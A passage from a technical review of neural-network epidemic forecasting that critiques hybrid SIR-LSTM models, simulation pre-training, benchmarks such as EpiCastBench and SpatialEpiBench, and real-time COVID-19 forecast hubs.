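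The fitted parameters raise a further doubt about whether the equation helped. For Lombardy, $\beta_1$ is 0.685, $\beta_2$ is 0.158 and $\gamma$ is 0.044. Almost everyone was still susceptible, so without the neighbours' term, infections would grow by about 64% a day, but in the test period they were falling. The LSTM's output must have cancelled the growth, which means the network was correcting the equation, the reverse of what was intended. This requires $I_e$ to be about −4 times $I$, which is possible because the LSTM's final layer allows negative values, but negative arrivals from other regions make no epidemiological sense.

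The trial with less data doesn't show how scarcity affects accuracy, either. At three and seven days ahead, the hybrid's errors were lower with 46 training days than with 81 in all three regions. But the shorter training period came with a test period twice as long, so the two sets of errors cover different weeks. The hybrid's advantage over the other models usually grew when data were scarcer. For seven-day forecasts in Lombardy, the feed-forward network's error was about twice the hybrid's with 81 training days and seven times the hybrid's with 46. For three-day forecasts in Emilia-Romagna with 81 training days, however, the two-parameter SIR equation had less than half the hybrid's error.

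A looser way to use the equations is to put them in the training loss, as physics-informed neural networks do. The network pays for missing the data and also for violating the equations:

$$\text{loss} = \omega_u \,\text{(error on the data)} + \omega_s\,\text{(violation of the equations)}.$$

Vadyala and Betgeri (2021), in *Predicting the spread of COVID-19 in Delhi, India*, used this loss with an SEIRD model, which has exposed and deceased compartments. They trained a recurrent network first on simulated data, then on 106 days of Delhi data from early 2021, and forecast the next 14 days. They report mean squared errors between 0.0013 and 0.0027 for the five compartments, with no baseline. The unit is unclear, but if it is a share of the population, the typical error for deaths is about 4.4% of everyone in Delhi, far more than the share who had died. No agency counts exposed people, so the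 "real data" for that compartment must come from a model. They conclude that limited training data did not significantly affect their method, but they never varied the amount of data.

Epidemiologically informed neural networks (EINNs), which Rodríguez, Cui and others published in 2023, use two networks. The first learns the hidden compartments over time and is penalized for violating the epidemic model's equations. It then passes what it has learned to a second network, which makes forecasts from several data sources. Training doesn't require observing every compartment or solving the equations. The developers report better short-term and long-term forecasts for COVID-19 and influenza in US states and regions.

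All these designs face the same dilemma about the transmission rate. If $\beta$ is constant, a lockdown makes the true data violate the equations, and the penalty pulls the forecast away from them. If $\beta$ can change every day, the equations rule out almost nothing. In the SIR model, any curve $I_t$ satisfies the equations once we set

$$\beta_t = \frac{I_{t+1} - (1-\gamma) I_t}{S_t I_t},$$

with $S$ and $I$ as shares of the population. The only restriction is that $\beta_t$ can't be negative, so infections can't fall faster than people recover. A useful model has to sit in between, with a transmission rate that changes slowly, and how slowly is a setting that a single wave can't determine. The effect of immunity remains, but early in 2020 only a small share of people had been infected, and the first waves turned mainly because behaviour and policy changed.

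### Borrowing from another disease

Transfer learning trains a network on one problem and reuses its weights on another. In early 2020, the obvious source of training data for COVID-19 was the SARS outbreak of 2003, the last time a new coronavirus had spread through China. Yang and colleagues trained an LSTM on the SARS data, added transmission parameters for COVID-19 and used it alongside an SEIR model to forecast the epidemic in China.

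Training an LSTM on the 2003 SARS epidemic gives it a complete wave, with a peak and an end, which the early COVID-19 series lacked. But this is only one wave, and it ended because of strict control of a disease that people mostly passed on after they fell ill. COVID-19 also spreads before symptoms. Mainland China counted about 5,300 SARS cases in 2003 and had about 80,000 COVID-19 cases by early March 2020. A network trained on SARS learns that outbreaks of this kind rise and then disappear within months. That happened in China in 2020, so a forecast of a decline was roughly right there, but the same network would have predicted a similar end for Italy or the United States. One success in the country whose past the network had learned doesn't show whether it transferred knowledge of epidemics or just the shape of one curve. A fair test would have compared it with the same LSTM trained on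 the COVID-19 data alone, in several countries.

Influenza offers far more data, with a new wave every year. CALI-Net, another network from Rodríguez's group, starts from a model trained on past flu seasons and adjusts it using signals related to COVID-19. It learns when to rely on the historical model and when to rely on the new signals, because a flu model can make forecasts worse when people's reasons for seeing a doctor change, a problem called negative transfer. CALI-Net forecast influenza-like illness, the share of doctor visits for fever with a cough or sore throat, while COVID-19 was distorting that figure. It did not forecast COVID-19 cases. Its target had years of history before the sudden disturbance, so its results are little evidence about the LSTMs of spring 2020, which faced a new disease with no history.

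### Pre-training on simulated outbreaks

A simulator can generate as many waves as a modeller wants, with known infection rates, peaks and endings. The modeller draws a set of parameters $\theta$, such as the reproduction number and the infectious period, runs the epidemic, and repeats this thousands of times. A network that trains on all the runs to minimise squared error learns to approximate

$$f(x) = \int E[\,y \mid x, \theta\,]\; p(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta,$$

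where $x$ is the recent curve and $y$ the future value. In other words, it forecasts the average future of the simulated epidemics that looked like this one so far. With enough runs it hardly overfits at all, and the modeller can check this on fresh simulations, which is impossible with one real wave. The generalisation gap returns as a distribution shift between the simulated world and the real one.

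The earlier SIR example shows how pre-training on simulated epidemics can fail. Two epidemics grow equally fast at first, but one peaks with 6% of people infectious and the other with 30%. If the simulator produces both equally often, the network forecasts a peak of 18%, which is wrong for both. A network that forecasts probabilities can at least give both outcomes. If the simulator produces only the second kind, the network forecasts 30% with high confidence, and a hundred days of real data from the rising phase can't correct that. Pre-training then replaces the missing information with the modeller's assumptions, which helps when those assumptions are sound.

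Training networks on simulated epidemics predates COVID-19. DEFSI, from Wang's group, simulated flu seasons with an SEIR model and trained a recurrent network on the resulting county curves. Wang and colleagues describe their aim as high-resolution forecasting with little or no high-resolution training data. But where counties have no surveillance data, the network learns the simulator's assumptions about how a state's cases are divided among them, and there are few real counts to check those assumptions against.

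Recent simulators cover a much wider range of outbreaks. In *Reservoir*, Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026) released 500,000 simulated outbreaks covering a billion days in total, an average of five and a half years each. Every run draws its own population, disease parameters and structure, so some have lasting immunity and others none. The transmission rate can change up to four times, on random dates and to random values, producing second and third waves. Seasons, imported cases and superspreading events add variation, and interventions can start when infections pass a threshold. A separate reporting model then adds missed cases, delays and day-to-day noise, so the network trains on data resembling the counts that a health agency receives, whereas Fong and Yeung's smooth curves had none of these features.

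In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model entirely on simulations like these and compared it with 48 other models on six diseases. The Reservoir paper, by some of the same researchers, gives the number of real diseases as 16 and reports high accuracy without any training on real data. Health agencies in several countries now use Mantis. These are the strongest results for any of the remedies, and a model is much less likely to do well by luck on several diseases than on a single hold-out.

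However, the simulator's designers knew how COVID-19 had turned out. Dudley and colleagues cite estimates of its reproduction number from 2021 and of its latent period from 2022. A model pre-trained in 2025 may therefore do well on data from spring 2020 partly because the simulator uses parameter ranges and wave patterns that nobody could have specified as confidently at the time. Step 9 of the protocol for leaks, which replaces later counts with absurd numbers, would not catch this, because no test value needs to enter the training data. A clean test would need a disease that emerges after the simulator is frozen.

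Reservoir also leaves out important effects, such as people becoming more careful when they hear of rising deaths and hospitals running out of beds. It isn't calibrated to a particular country. Its transmission rate changes on dates that don't depend on the epidemic's course, whereas real restrictions loosened after cases fell, which helped to start the next wave. The threshold interventions reproduce some of this, but a network can't learn from these runs about the gradual, voluntary caution that flattened many real curves.

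*Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* presents CAPE, a model trained on both simulated and historical series. Its simulator assembles random disease models from 12 kinds of compartment and more than 20 kinds of transition, and rejects those with no valid path to infection. The simulator's noise is cruder than Reservoir's because it is scaled to the variation of the whole series, so it is as large in quiet weeks as at the peak. CAPE still reportedly outperformed competing models on 17 diseases without retraining. However, general foundation models trained on unrelated series also mostly beat LSTMs on the epidemic data in *EpiCastBench* (2026), so a pre-trained model's good score doesn't by itself show that the epidemic simulations helped.

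The clearest evidence on simulated data comes from *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026). Its model, Influpaint, treats a flu season as an image with weeks along one side and US states along the other, and learns to fill in the missing weeks by removing noise step by step. Influpaint is not a recurrent network, but it has the same data problem, since only 20 real seasons were available. Lemaitre and Lessler added 1,240 simulated seasons from the Flu Scenario Modeling Hub, a collection of flu models, and from a modelling pipeline called flepiMoP. They compared four versions that differed only in their mix of training data, scoring each on the same state forecasts for 2023–24 and 2024–25.

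| Training data | Different seasons | Total WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 30% real, 70% simulated | 1,260 | 647,816 |
| 70% real, 30% simulated | 1,260 | 704,939 |
| Real only | 20 | 707,704 |
| Simulated only | 1,240 | 724,125 |

The best mixture scored 8.5% better than real data alone. Simulations alone did worse than the 20 real seasons, although there were 62 times as many of them, which suggests that simulated flu still differs considerably from real flu. The second mixture barely improved on real data. Real seasons made up 70% of it, so each one appeared about 145 times as often as each simulated season, compared with about 27 times in the best mixture. The network may therefore have begun to memorise the real seasons, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't report training errors. Some of the 8.5% may be luck, because each mixture's score comes from a single model and Lemaitre and Lessler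 compared the mixtures on the same seasons they report results for. They also tried simpler ways of enlarging the data, such as resampling the counts at random and rescaling the height of a season, but these generally made the forecasts worse.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) tested a pre-trained model on disease data from Thailand, using periods around known policy changes. Marking the date of the change in the model's input improved its forecasts without retraining, most of all when the forecast period spanned that date. The model could apparently handle the data before and after a change but had trouble detecting when the change happened. Marking the date is useful for a lockdown that a government announces in advance, but a new variant has no announced date, and case counts may already have turned by the time laboratories identify it.

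## Benchmarks that repeat the test across many dates and diseases

Researchers usually tested the remedies above on one disease, often over a period they had picked themselves. A benchmark runs many methods through one fixed procedure on many series, which leaves less room for luck. In one 2026 benchmark, no method beat the last-value baseline even half the time. In another, the "naive" baseline had the highest typical error of 15 methods, and models pre-trained on unrelated data had the lowest. These results seem to conflict mostly because the second benchmark's "naive" forecast, judging by its tables, is almost certainly not the last value.

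### Eleven spatial networks against the last value

*SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) contains 11 datasets. Nine are daily, including COVID-19 cases in the United States, Canada and Australia and several US hospital and doctor-visit series. Two are weekly and cover US flu-like illness from 2010 to 2019 and US deaths from pneumonia, flu or COVID-19. The paper tests 11 networks that use a map of which regions border each other. It also tests three methods that ignore the map, which are repeating the last value, ARIMA, and DLinear, a linear model that splits a series into a trend and a remainder. Three of the networks (DCRNN, AGCRN and GTS) are recurrent, with 16 or 32 units, but the benchmark does not include a plain LSTM.

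Each model received the latest 100 observations, with 80% used for training and 20% for validation. For each forecast, it read 12 observations and predicted 1 to 28 days or one to four weeks ahead. The researchers trained a new model from scratch after every eight forecast origins. A daily series of three years gives nearly 1,000 origins and about 120 retrainings. The training data were as scarce as in spring 2020, with about 70 windows for one-day forecasts and 40 to 50 for 28-day forecasts, although each window covered all the regions.

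Every method beat the last-value forecast less than half the time, often far less, and most had a substantially higher RMSE. ARIMA was at a disadvantage because Lyu and colleagues fixed it at $p=1$, $d=q=0$. Without differencing, its forecasts drift back towards the average of the last 100 days, which is a poor assumption during a wave.

The win rate is harsh on networks that make tiny errors on sparse series. In the Australian data, 52% of the values are zero. When one zero follows another, the last-value forecast is exactly right, so a network that predicts 0.01 cases loses. Such small errors barely affect the RMSE, but the baseline did better on that measure too.

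The networks did much better on some diseases than on others. Averaged over 12 COVID-era series, the spatial networks' error was 82% above that of a forecast that repeats the last value. It was 13% below on flu-like illness and 20% below on hospital admissions for RSV, a common winter virus. A hundred weeks of flu data cover almost two winters, whereas a hundred days of COVID-19 data cover one wave at most. But the weekly deaths series also had 100 weeks of training data, and the networks' error there was about 1.80 times that of the last value, calculated from the published averages. COVID-19 waves did not come back at the same time each year, so the networks learned less from a second year of data.

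Even on flu, a simple rule was about as accurate as the best network. Repeating the value from 52 weeks earlier had an error of 0.82 in one supplementary comparison, against 1.08 for repeating the last value. The best network in another comparison had an error of 0.824. The two comparisons may not cover exactly the same dates, so their errors are only roughly comparable.

### Outbreaks and epidemic priors

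Lyu and colleagues scored forecasts separately for periods of significant growth in each region. Even in these periods, when a last-value forecast should do badly because cases are climbing, almost no method beat it. All but two did significantly worse, with errors up to 12% higher. The methods also strongly underpredicted during outbreaks and slightly overpredicted at other times.

Even the best possible forecaster would show part of that bias. Suppose next week's count is equally likely to be 80 or 120, so the best forecast is 100. That forecast is right on average, but it is 20 too low in every week when cases rise to 120. Lyu and colleagues selected rising weeks like these because they marked outbreaks using the full series, including the days to be forecast. This selection also makes the last value too low as a forecast, so it doesn't explain why the networks lost to it.

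They then added epidemic knowledge to the networks through four kinds of patch: a correction for the day or week of the year, a training loss that skips zeros and outliers, a penalty based on transmission equations, and the epidemiologically informed design described earlier. The calendar and filtering patches cut the RMSE by more than 20% in some cases, while the equations more often cut it by 5% to 15%. But adding a patch made forecasts worse more often than it improved them. When the researchers picked the best combination for each method and dataset after seeing the results, the RMSE fell by 9% on average. Many methods still did worse than repeating the last value.

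Many methods score 10% to 25% better when zeros and outliers are left out, but this may be partly because doing so excludes many of the peaks that hospitals most need to know about. The outlier rule flags around 10% of values in most of these datasets, compared with about 0.7% if the values were normally distributed. Epidemic curves are low most of the time and high for a few weeks, so many of the flagged values are probably peaks.

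The map did not help forecasts much. Lyu and colleagues had an automated search agent write and test forecasting code for 24 hours, with instructions to exploit the map. The resulting model beat a forecast that repeats the last observed value on 6 of the 11 datasets, and it kept much of its advantage when they removed everything that used the map. Forecasting 295 hospital areas instead of 51 states did not change the conclusion. At seven days ahead, the best spatial network had an error of 0.845, against 0.808 for the last-value forecast.

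### Forty datasets and a doubtful baseline

*EpiCastBench* covers 40 datasets, including 21 on COVID-19 and 9 on dengue, with 60 to 2,088 time points each. It compares 15 models, including an LSTM and DeepAR, a recurrent network that makes probabilistic forecasts. All the trained networks took 24 values as input, forecast 12, and trained for 50 epochs with one random seed and the software's default settings. Two time-series foundation models, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2, forecast zero-shot, meaning they had no training on the diseases.

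The table gives the average rank of selected models, from 1 (best) to 15 (worst), at the shortest horizon (7 days, 4 weeks or 6 months). The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) divides each error by the average of the forecast and the true value, so it cannot exceed 200%.

| Model | MASE | RMSE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.04 | 2.80 | 4.12 |
| TimesFM | 2.43 | 3.44 | 2.75 |
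| Random forest | 6.04 | 8.07 | 4.88 |
| DLinear | 8.79 | 7.37 | 9.00 |
| DeepAR | 9.26 | 10.34 | 11.45 |
| LSTM | 9.35 | 10.24 | 11.30 |
| "Naive" | 10.29 | 11.98 | 10.05 |
| N-BEATS (feed-forward network) | 11.83 | 8.76 | 10.57 |

The LSTM ranked 10th of 15 by MASE, 12th by RMSE and 14th by SMAPE. The "naive" forecast was worst by median error and by RMSE rank, but it ranked above both recurrent networks by SMAPE.

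*EpiCastBench* describes the naive model as a random walk that repeats the last observation, but the model's errors on the Indian dataset are too large for that. The dataset evidently contains cumulative totals, although the benchmark describes its data as new cases. India had about 34 million confirmed cases at the end of October 2021, an average of 1.1 million for each of the 31 regions, which is about the same as the LSTM's average error. The country was reporting some 14,000 new cases a day. Repeating the last total for a week would therefore have given an average error of about 1,800 cases per region, but the naive model's error was 636,000.

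The model's forecasts look like the average of the training data. On the Czech dataset it missed by 217 cases per region per day, while most other models missed by one or two. Czechia recorded roughly 4.7 million cases, an average of 218 per region per day over 14 regions and 1,542 days. By the last week of May 2024 hardly anyone was still reporting cases, so repeating the last recorded value would have been almost exactly right.

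If so, *EpiCastBench* contains no last-value baseline, and its finding that the baseline did worst does not apply to the one Lyu and colleagues used. In the Indian data, a true last-value forecast, with an estimated error of 1,800, would have ranked third, behind TimesFM (486) and Chronos-2 (516). It would have ranked ahead of every model trained on the data, the best of which was a feed-forward network called KAN, with an error of about 3,900. Cumulative totals favor last-value forecasts, so this one dataset does not show how they would have ranked overall.

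### One origin, often in a quiet week

*EpiCastBench* describes its protocol as fixed-origin in one place and as rolling-window in another. The formulas in its appendix suggest that each dataset has one forecast origin per horizon. The MASE formula sums the errors from step $N+1$ to step $N+h$, where $N$ is the size of the training sample and $h$ the horizon. The formulas for the other three measures also cover only $h$ steps, and none of the four averages over several origins. The omission of the 30-day forecast for Spain, which *EpiCastBench* considers unreliable, is consistent with this. The Spanish series has 65 days, so holding out 30 leaves 35, one fewer than a single training example needs.

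This benchmark again uses a single hold-out period per dataset, repeating the test over 40 datasets instead of many dates. Testing on several diseases protects against one lucky series, but not against a bias shared by the test periods. Many of the COVID-19 series end in 2023 or 2024, when testing had dwindled and counts were low and flat. In 10 of the 21 COVID-19 datasets, Chronos-2 had a short-term MASE below 0.2, so its error was less than a fifth of the average step-to-step change during training. Such scores mostly reflect how well a model predicts that a quiet period will continue.

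The benchmark's significance tests treat the 40 datasets as independent, but more than half follow the same pandemic, and the EU dataset includes several countries that also have their own datasets. The two foundation models lead by too much for this dependence to reverse the result, but the evidence is closer to a handful of independent tests than to 40.

MASE can also become extremely large on sparse data, where its denominator is close to zero. For example, N-BEATS has a MASE of 4,175 for dengue in Taiwan. Such values affect ranks less than averages, which is a good reason to compare models by rank and ignore the averages.

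### An LSTM that forecast almost nothing

The LSTM's errors suggest that it ranked poorly because it underfit, not because it overfit. On monthly tuberculosis cases in Chinese provinces, its SMAPE is 199.9%, and a forecast of exactly zero would score 200%. This corresponds to forecasts of about 0.03% of the true count, or less than one case a month in provinces that averaged about 2,000. The errors for India show the same failure.

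The networks probably forecast poorly because they were trained on raw counts. An LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the output weights must grow very large before the forecast can reach the thousands. The Chinese series has 60 months and, with the last six held out, gives 19 training windows. These probably fit into one batch, so 50 epochs amount to 50 updates. Common optimisers move each weight by about 0.001 per update, so no weight would move by more than about 0.05, and the forecasts would have stayed far below the counts. A random forest averages counts from its training data, so its forecasts start at the right scale, which may be why it ranked well above the LSTM.

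This also explains some of the recurrent networks' successes. DeepAR had the lowest MASE of all the models for COVID-19 in Chile, with an average error of 1.4 cases a day. In that data 71% of the values are zero, so a network that predicts almost no cases does well.

*EpiCastBench* presents the default settings as reference points and acknowledges that tuning could improve the results. That is reasonable for a benchmark that others will build on, but its LSTM results mainly show how a network performs after too few training updates. They are weak evidence of what a competent modeller could achieve with the same data.

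### How much the two benchmarks disagree

| | Lyu and colleagues | *EpiCastBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast origins per dataset | hundreds or more | apparently one per horizon |
| Training data | latest 100 observations | everything before the test block |
| Network settings | grid search on the first training window | software defaults |
| Epochs | 100 | 50 |
| Main measures | win rate and RMSE relative to the last value | MASE and RMSE, ranked |
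| True last-value baseline | yes | apparently not |
| Foundation models | none | TimesFM and Chronos-2 |
| Recurrent networks | three, all with a map | LSTM and DeepAR |

DLinear is the only trained model in both benchmarks. It did worse than repeating the last value in one and better than the "naive" forecast in the other, as one would expect if the "naive" forecast is the training average. The benchmarks don't conflict on recurrent networks, because they tested different ones and neither set did well. They don't conflict on foundation models either, because Lyu and colleagues tested none.

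The number of forecast origins could still explain a difference in results for any model that both benchmarks had tested. A network that accurately forecasts a quiet period would do well in *EpiCastBench* but might fail in most of the outbreak periods that Lyu and colleagues scored. Running TimesFM and Chronos-2 through the rolling test would show whether they beat a forecast that repeats the last value when cases are changing, which neither benchmark shows.

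### Could the foundation models have seen these epidemics before?

"Zero-shot" means that nobody trained the model on the test series for this purpose, but if the model was pre-trained on public COVID-19 data, that data could have included the same weeks used to test it. This overlap is possible because the last observation in all 40 datasets dates from May 2024, and Chronos-2 appeared in 2025.

According to *EpiCastBench*, Chronos-2 learned from large synthetic datasets and TimesFM from a mixture of real and synthetic series. If that is right about Chronos-2, the model cannot have memorised a real outbreak. TimesFM could have picked up traces of real outbreaks indirectly, because its developers trained the original version largely on Google search trends and Wikipedia page views. Searches for flu symptoms or COVID-19 tests rise and fall with cases.

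Memorisation probably isn't the main reason for the good results. The model described as synthetic-only did about as well as the one with real training data, and both clearly beat the others on measles in the United States in 1979, with MASE values of 5.6 and 6.1 against 10.3 for the next best model. But *EpiCastBench* does not check for overlap between training and test data, and overlap is the biggest problem for the short series from early 2020, where pre-training matters most. As with models pre-trained on simulations, a fair comparison would use only outbreaks that began after the training data ended.

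Two earlier papers raised the same issue, and both share a researcher with EpiCastBench. *Do We Really Need Foundation Models for Multi-Step-Ahead Epidemic Forecasting?* (Dey and colleagues, 2024) used 15 datasets, and *Zero-shot forecasting of epidemics* (Panja and colleagues, 2025) used 11. Lyu and colleagues list both as rolling evaluations on single series and cite them for the strong performance of ARIMA and DLinear on epidemic data. That fits the pattern of simple methods performing well when the test covers many dates, though the citation doesn't give the size of the gap between them and the foundation models.

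### Ten thousand separate outbreaks

The test closest to the situation of spring 2020 treats every outbreak as a new one. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *IDOBE*, cut long surveillance records into 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases. They smoothed each series, split it at the low points between waves, kept the segments that lasted 8 to 52 weeks, and added four weeks of data on either side of each. Eleven models, including a plain RNN, a GRU and an LSTM, then forecast one to four weeks ahead as each outbreak progressed, using all the data up to the forecast date.

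Feed-forward networks were the most robust, and statistical methods (ARIMA and exponential smoothing) had a slight edge before the peak. Recurrent networks led in neither respect. The pre-peak result is more useful, because forecasters then have the least data and the most to gain. It also agrees with the argument that a flexible model has little to learn from a rising curve. None of the 11 models simply repeats the last observed value, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the feed-forward networks beat that baseline.

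The collection covers a long period, but unevenly. Three quarters of the outbreaks come from historical records of diseases such as polio, measles, smallpox and diphtheria, mostly from before vaccines reduced them. COVID-19 accounts for 13%. An overall ranking therefore mainly reflects performance on childhood infections and other old diseases in US states and cities. Many of these diseases returned on a regular cycle.

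Cutting the series into waves also uses hindsight. Adiga and colleagues locate the start of a wave from the whole curve and discard waves that turned out to be short. A forecaster in the second week of an outbreak does not yet know whether it will last eight weeks. The hindsight helps all 11 models equally, so it affects the size of the errors more than the ranking.

### A sliding-window LSTM over three years of COVID-19

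Botz and colleagues compared an ordinary LSTM with four other models in forecasting COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in Germany and France from 2020 to 2023. Every seven days they retrained all five models on the latest 70 days of data and forecast the next 14 days, which gave 140 test windows for each series. The other models were ARIMA, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the last seven days of data, and two tree-based methods, random forest and XGBoost.

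The LSTM took seven days of data at a time as input. Because a single series provided too few training examples, one network was trained on all the regions together, plus the national series. The table gives the MAPE of the LSTM and ARIMA.

| Target | LSTM, national | ARIMA, national | LSTM, regions | ARIMA, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 38.1 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 24.9 |
| Admissions, Germany | 29.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 | 17.6 |
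| Deaths, Germany | 37.6 | 21.2 | 26.9 | 25.4 |
| Cases, France | 45.9 | 22.7 | 37.5 | 25.1 |
| Admissions, France | 33.6 | 16.8 | 29.4 | 23.1 |
| Deaths, France | 30.6 | 17.1 | 22.7 | 21.4 |

The LSTM had the highest error of the five models in all six national series. On regional deaths it was second only to ARIMA in both countries. National counts are smoother than regional ones, which helped ARIMA. From regional to national series, its error on German admissions fell from 17.6% to 8.9%, while the LSTM's rose slightly, which noise in the counts can't explain. Only one of the 17 German series was national, and its counts were far higher than any region's, so the pooled network had few examples at that level.

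The LSTM's accuracy also varied more than the average errors show. On regional cases in Germany, its error had a standard error of 7.4 points across the test windows, compared with 1.1 for ARIMA. Its forecasts were usually tolerable but sometimes very poor. It ranked above the straight line and both tree-based methods in an overall ranking based on pairwise comparisons, which gives less weight to a few very bad weeks.

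The LSTM's training set may have included data from the test period. Botz and colleagues report 63 training windows per region from 70 days, but with seven days of input and 14 of output, only 50 fit. If they did train on 63, the targets of the last 13 extended into the test period. The LSTM still performed worse in the comparison, so such a leak would not change the conclusion about it.

The study centers on a dynamic ensemble, in which a small network weights the five forecasts by each model's recent performance. The ensemble was significantly better than ARIMA overall. In the winter of 2023–24, its error was lower than ARIMA's for national German cases (18.4% against 19.5%) but higher for national admissions (16.5% against 13.6%).

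The ensemble's inputs raise a doubt about the comparison because they include each model's error in the previous test window. The windows are 14 days long and start seven days apart. If "previous" means the window that started a week earlier, its second half overlaps the first week of the current forecast, so the inputs included information about how accurate the models were during that week. The same problem would affect a simpler rule in the study, which always picks the model that did best in the previous window and which performed as well as ARIMA. Using the window that started two weeks earlier would have avoided the problem.

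### Recurrent networks on short and long series

Recurrent networks usually rank in the middle or lower half of these comparisons, behind ARIMA, tree-based methods or feed-forward networks, and well behind foundation models when those are included. Pooling data across regions brought the German and French LSTM close to ARIMA only for regional deaths.

The LSTM did not rank better on longer series in *EpiCastBench*. Its average rank, calculated from the benchmark's short-horizon MASE values, is about 9 on the 7 datasets with fewer than 100 time points, about 9 on the 16 with 100 to 500, and about 10 on the 17 that are longer. The foundation models won most of the comparisons in all three groups. The result is less informative because the LSTM was not trained properly. If too few updates held it back, longer series should have helped by providing both more information and more updates per epoch,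 but the other models gained too.

The shortest dataset had 60 months of Chinese tuberculosis data. Holding out 24 months left 36, just enough for one training window per province. Random forests, XGBoost and DLinear did better on this dataset than the more complex models, including the foundation models. With several hundred observations, the foundation models led more consistently, even on series with many zeros.

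Lyu and colleagues made the cleaner comparison, since they changed only the length of the training period. They doubled it from 100 to 200 observations on five datasets and reported the best method for each. The lowest error fell on two datasets, from 0.914 to 0.818 for US cases and from 0.824 to 0.811 for flu-like illness. It stayed the same on two and rose from 0.687 to 0.711 on RSV, where older seasons may have been misleading. The same method won on each dataset at both lengths, and it was never one of the three recurrent networks. A recurrent network might overtake the others with more data, since 200 days is still shorter than many of the series available by 2021. But for COVID-19 cases in Italy, where the data cover more than two years, repeating the last observed value gave the best forecast at both lengths.

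## Forecasts submitted in real time

Researchers made the forecasts in the benchmarks above after the outbreaks had ended. A forecast hub collects forecasts for future weeks and scores them once the counts arrive. Teams submitted forecasts from recurrent networks to the COVID-19 hubs, but the best-documented deep-learning entry was a small feed-forward network. Its developers had doubted that one month of data was enough to train a recurrent network.

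### How a hub works

The organisers of a hub set the targets that teams forecast. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, describe the European hub, where the targets were weekly reported cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead, or 256 targets a week. For each target, a team could submit up to 23 quantiles, values that the true count should fall below with a stated probability. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles together form a 95% interval. Teams had to submit within two days after the latest week's data were complete.

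The organisers then combine the entries into an ensemble, quantile by quantile. Both the US and the European hub first used the mean and later switched to the median. The European hub switched because a few outlying forecasts had made the mean's ranges extremely wide. If three teams forecast 100, 110 and 2,000 deaths, the mean is 737 and the median is 110.

Every entry also competes with a baseline whose median is the latest weekly count and whose range comes from past week-to-week changes. The main measure is the weighted interval score (WIS). Simple averages of this score would be unfair, because a team that took part only in a quiet summer would have small errors. The US hub therefore compares models in pairs. If $\theta_{ij}$ is model $i$'s average WIS divided by model $j$'s, over the forecasts that both made, then

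$$\theta_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\theta_{ij}\Big)^{1/M}, \qquad \text{relative WIS}_i = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}},$$

where $M$ is the number of models. A relative WIS below 1 is better than the baseline.

Because teams submit forecasts before the outcome exists, test data cannot leak into their models, and every team has to work with unrevised counts. Late submissions weaken this safeguard slightly. In the main US evaluation, teams submitted or changed 230 of 3,555 files (6%) more than 24 hours after the deadline, though they stated that they were correcting coding errors and had used no later data.

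Hand adjustments and changing models make a hub much less useful for comparing methods, as the section on test designs noted. Teams also used different inputs, and some had mobility data while others had only death counts. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports 110 models by May 2022 and no restrictions on the information or code that teams used. The hub collected no experiments in which a team removed one component and kept the rest.

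### Deaths

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths in the 50 US states from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Of the 28 models that had submitted regularly, 18 had a lower WIS than the baseline, including the ensemble, which did best. The table gives results for the ensemble, the baseline and four other entries. Coverage is the share of true values that fell inside the interval.

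| Entry | Method | Relative WIS | Relative absolute error | 50% interval coverage | 95% interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | median of the entries | 0.61 | 0.66 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | compartment model | 0.63 | 0.67 | 56% | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | feed-forward network | 0.75 | 0.82 | 41% | 84% |
| MOBS-GLEAM | mechanistic simulation | 0.77 | 0.78 | 37% | 71% |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | GLEAM plus a recurrent network | 0.83 | 0.78 | 70% | 91% |
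| Hub baseline | last value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |

Forecasts became less accurate at longer horizons, but the baseline's accuracy fell faster than that of most other models. One week ahead, the baseline had an average WIS of 35.8, and 11 models had a lower one. Four weeks ahead, its average was 70.1, and 19 models had a lower one. Deaths change little in one week, so it is hard to improve on the last value as a forecast, but a wave can build or collapse within a month.

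Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2022), in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, found the same pattern when they compared the official US ensemble with a very simple rule. The rule smooths the weekly deaths to get $w_t$ and continues the latest change in a straight line:

$$\hat{y}_{t+k} = w_t + k\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

From June 2020 to June 2021, the rule's one-week forecasts of national deaths had a total error of 49,925, compared with 52,885 for the ensemble and 52,660 for a forecast without the trend term, which is close to repeating the last value. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble's total error was about 35% smaller than the rule's. When the researchers repeated the one-week comparison with data to January 2022, the ensemble's total error was 84,870 and the rule's was 93,645.

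Even the one-week tie probably overstates the simple rule's accuracy. The ensemble's forecasts were made in real time, but the researchers computed the rule's forecasts afterwards, apparently from death counts that had since been corrected.

The European ensemble also did well, scoring better than 91% of the models that forecast deaths and 83% of those that forecast cases from March 2021 to March 2022. Its accuracy on deaths was stable up to four weeks ahead, while its accuracy on cases declined with the horizon. Sherratt and colleagues advise users to give death forecasts more weight than case forecasts beyond two weeks. Deaths are easier to forecast because many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already in the case counts, and there is no comparable early signal for cases.

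### Cases and turning points

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases. Of 22 teams' models, only 7 beat the baseline for states and 11 for the country as a whole. Most models were overconfident, and the worst one's 95% intervals contained the true count as little as 23% of the time.

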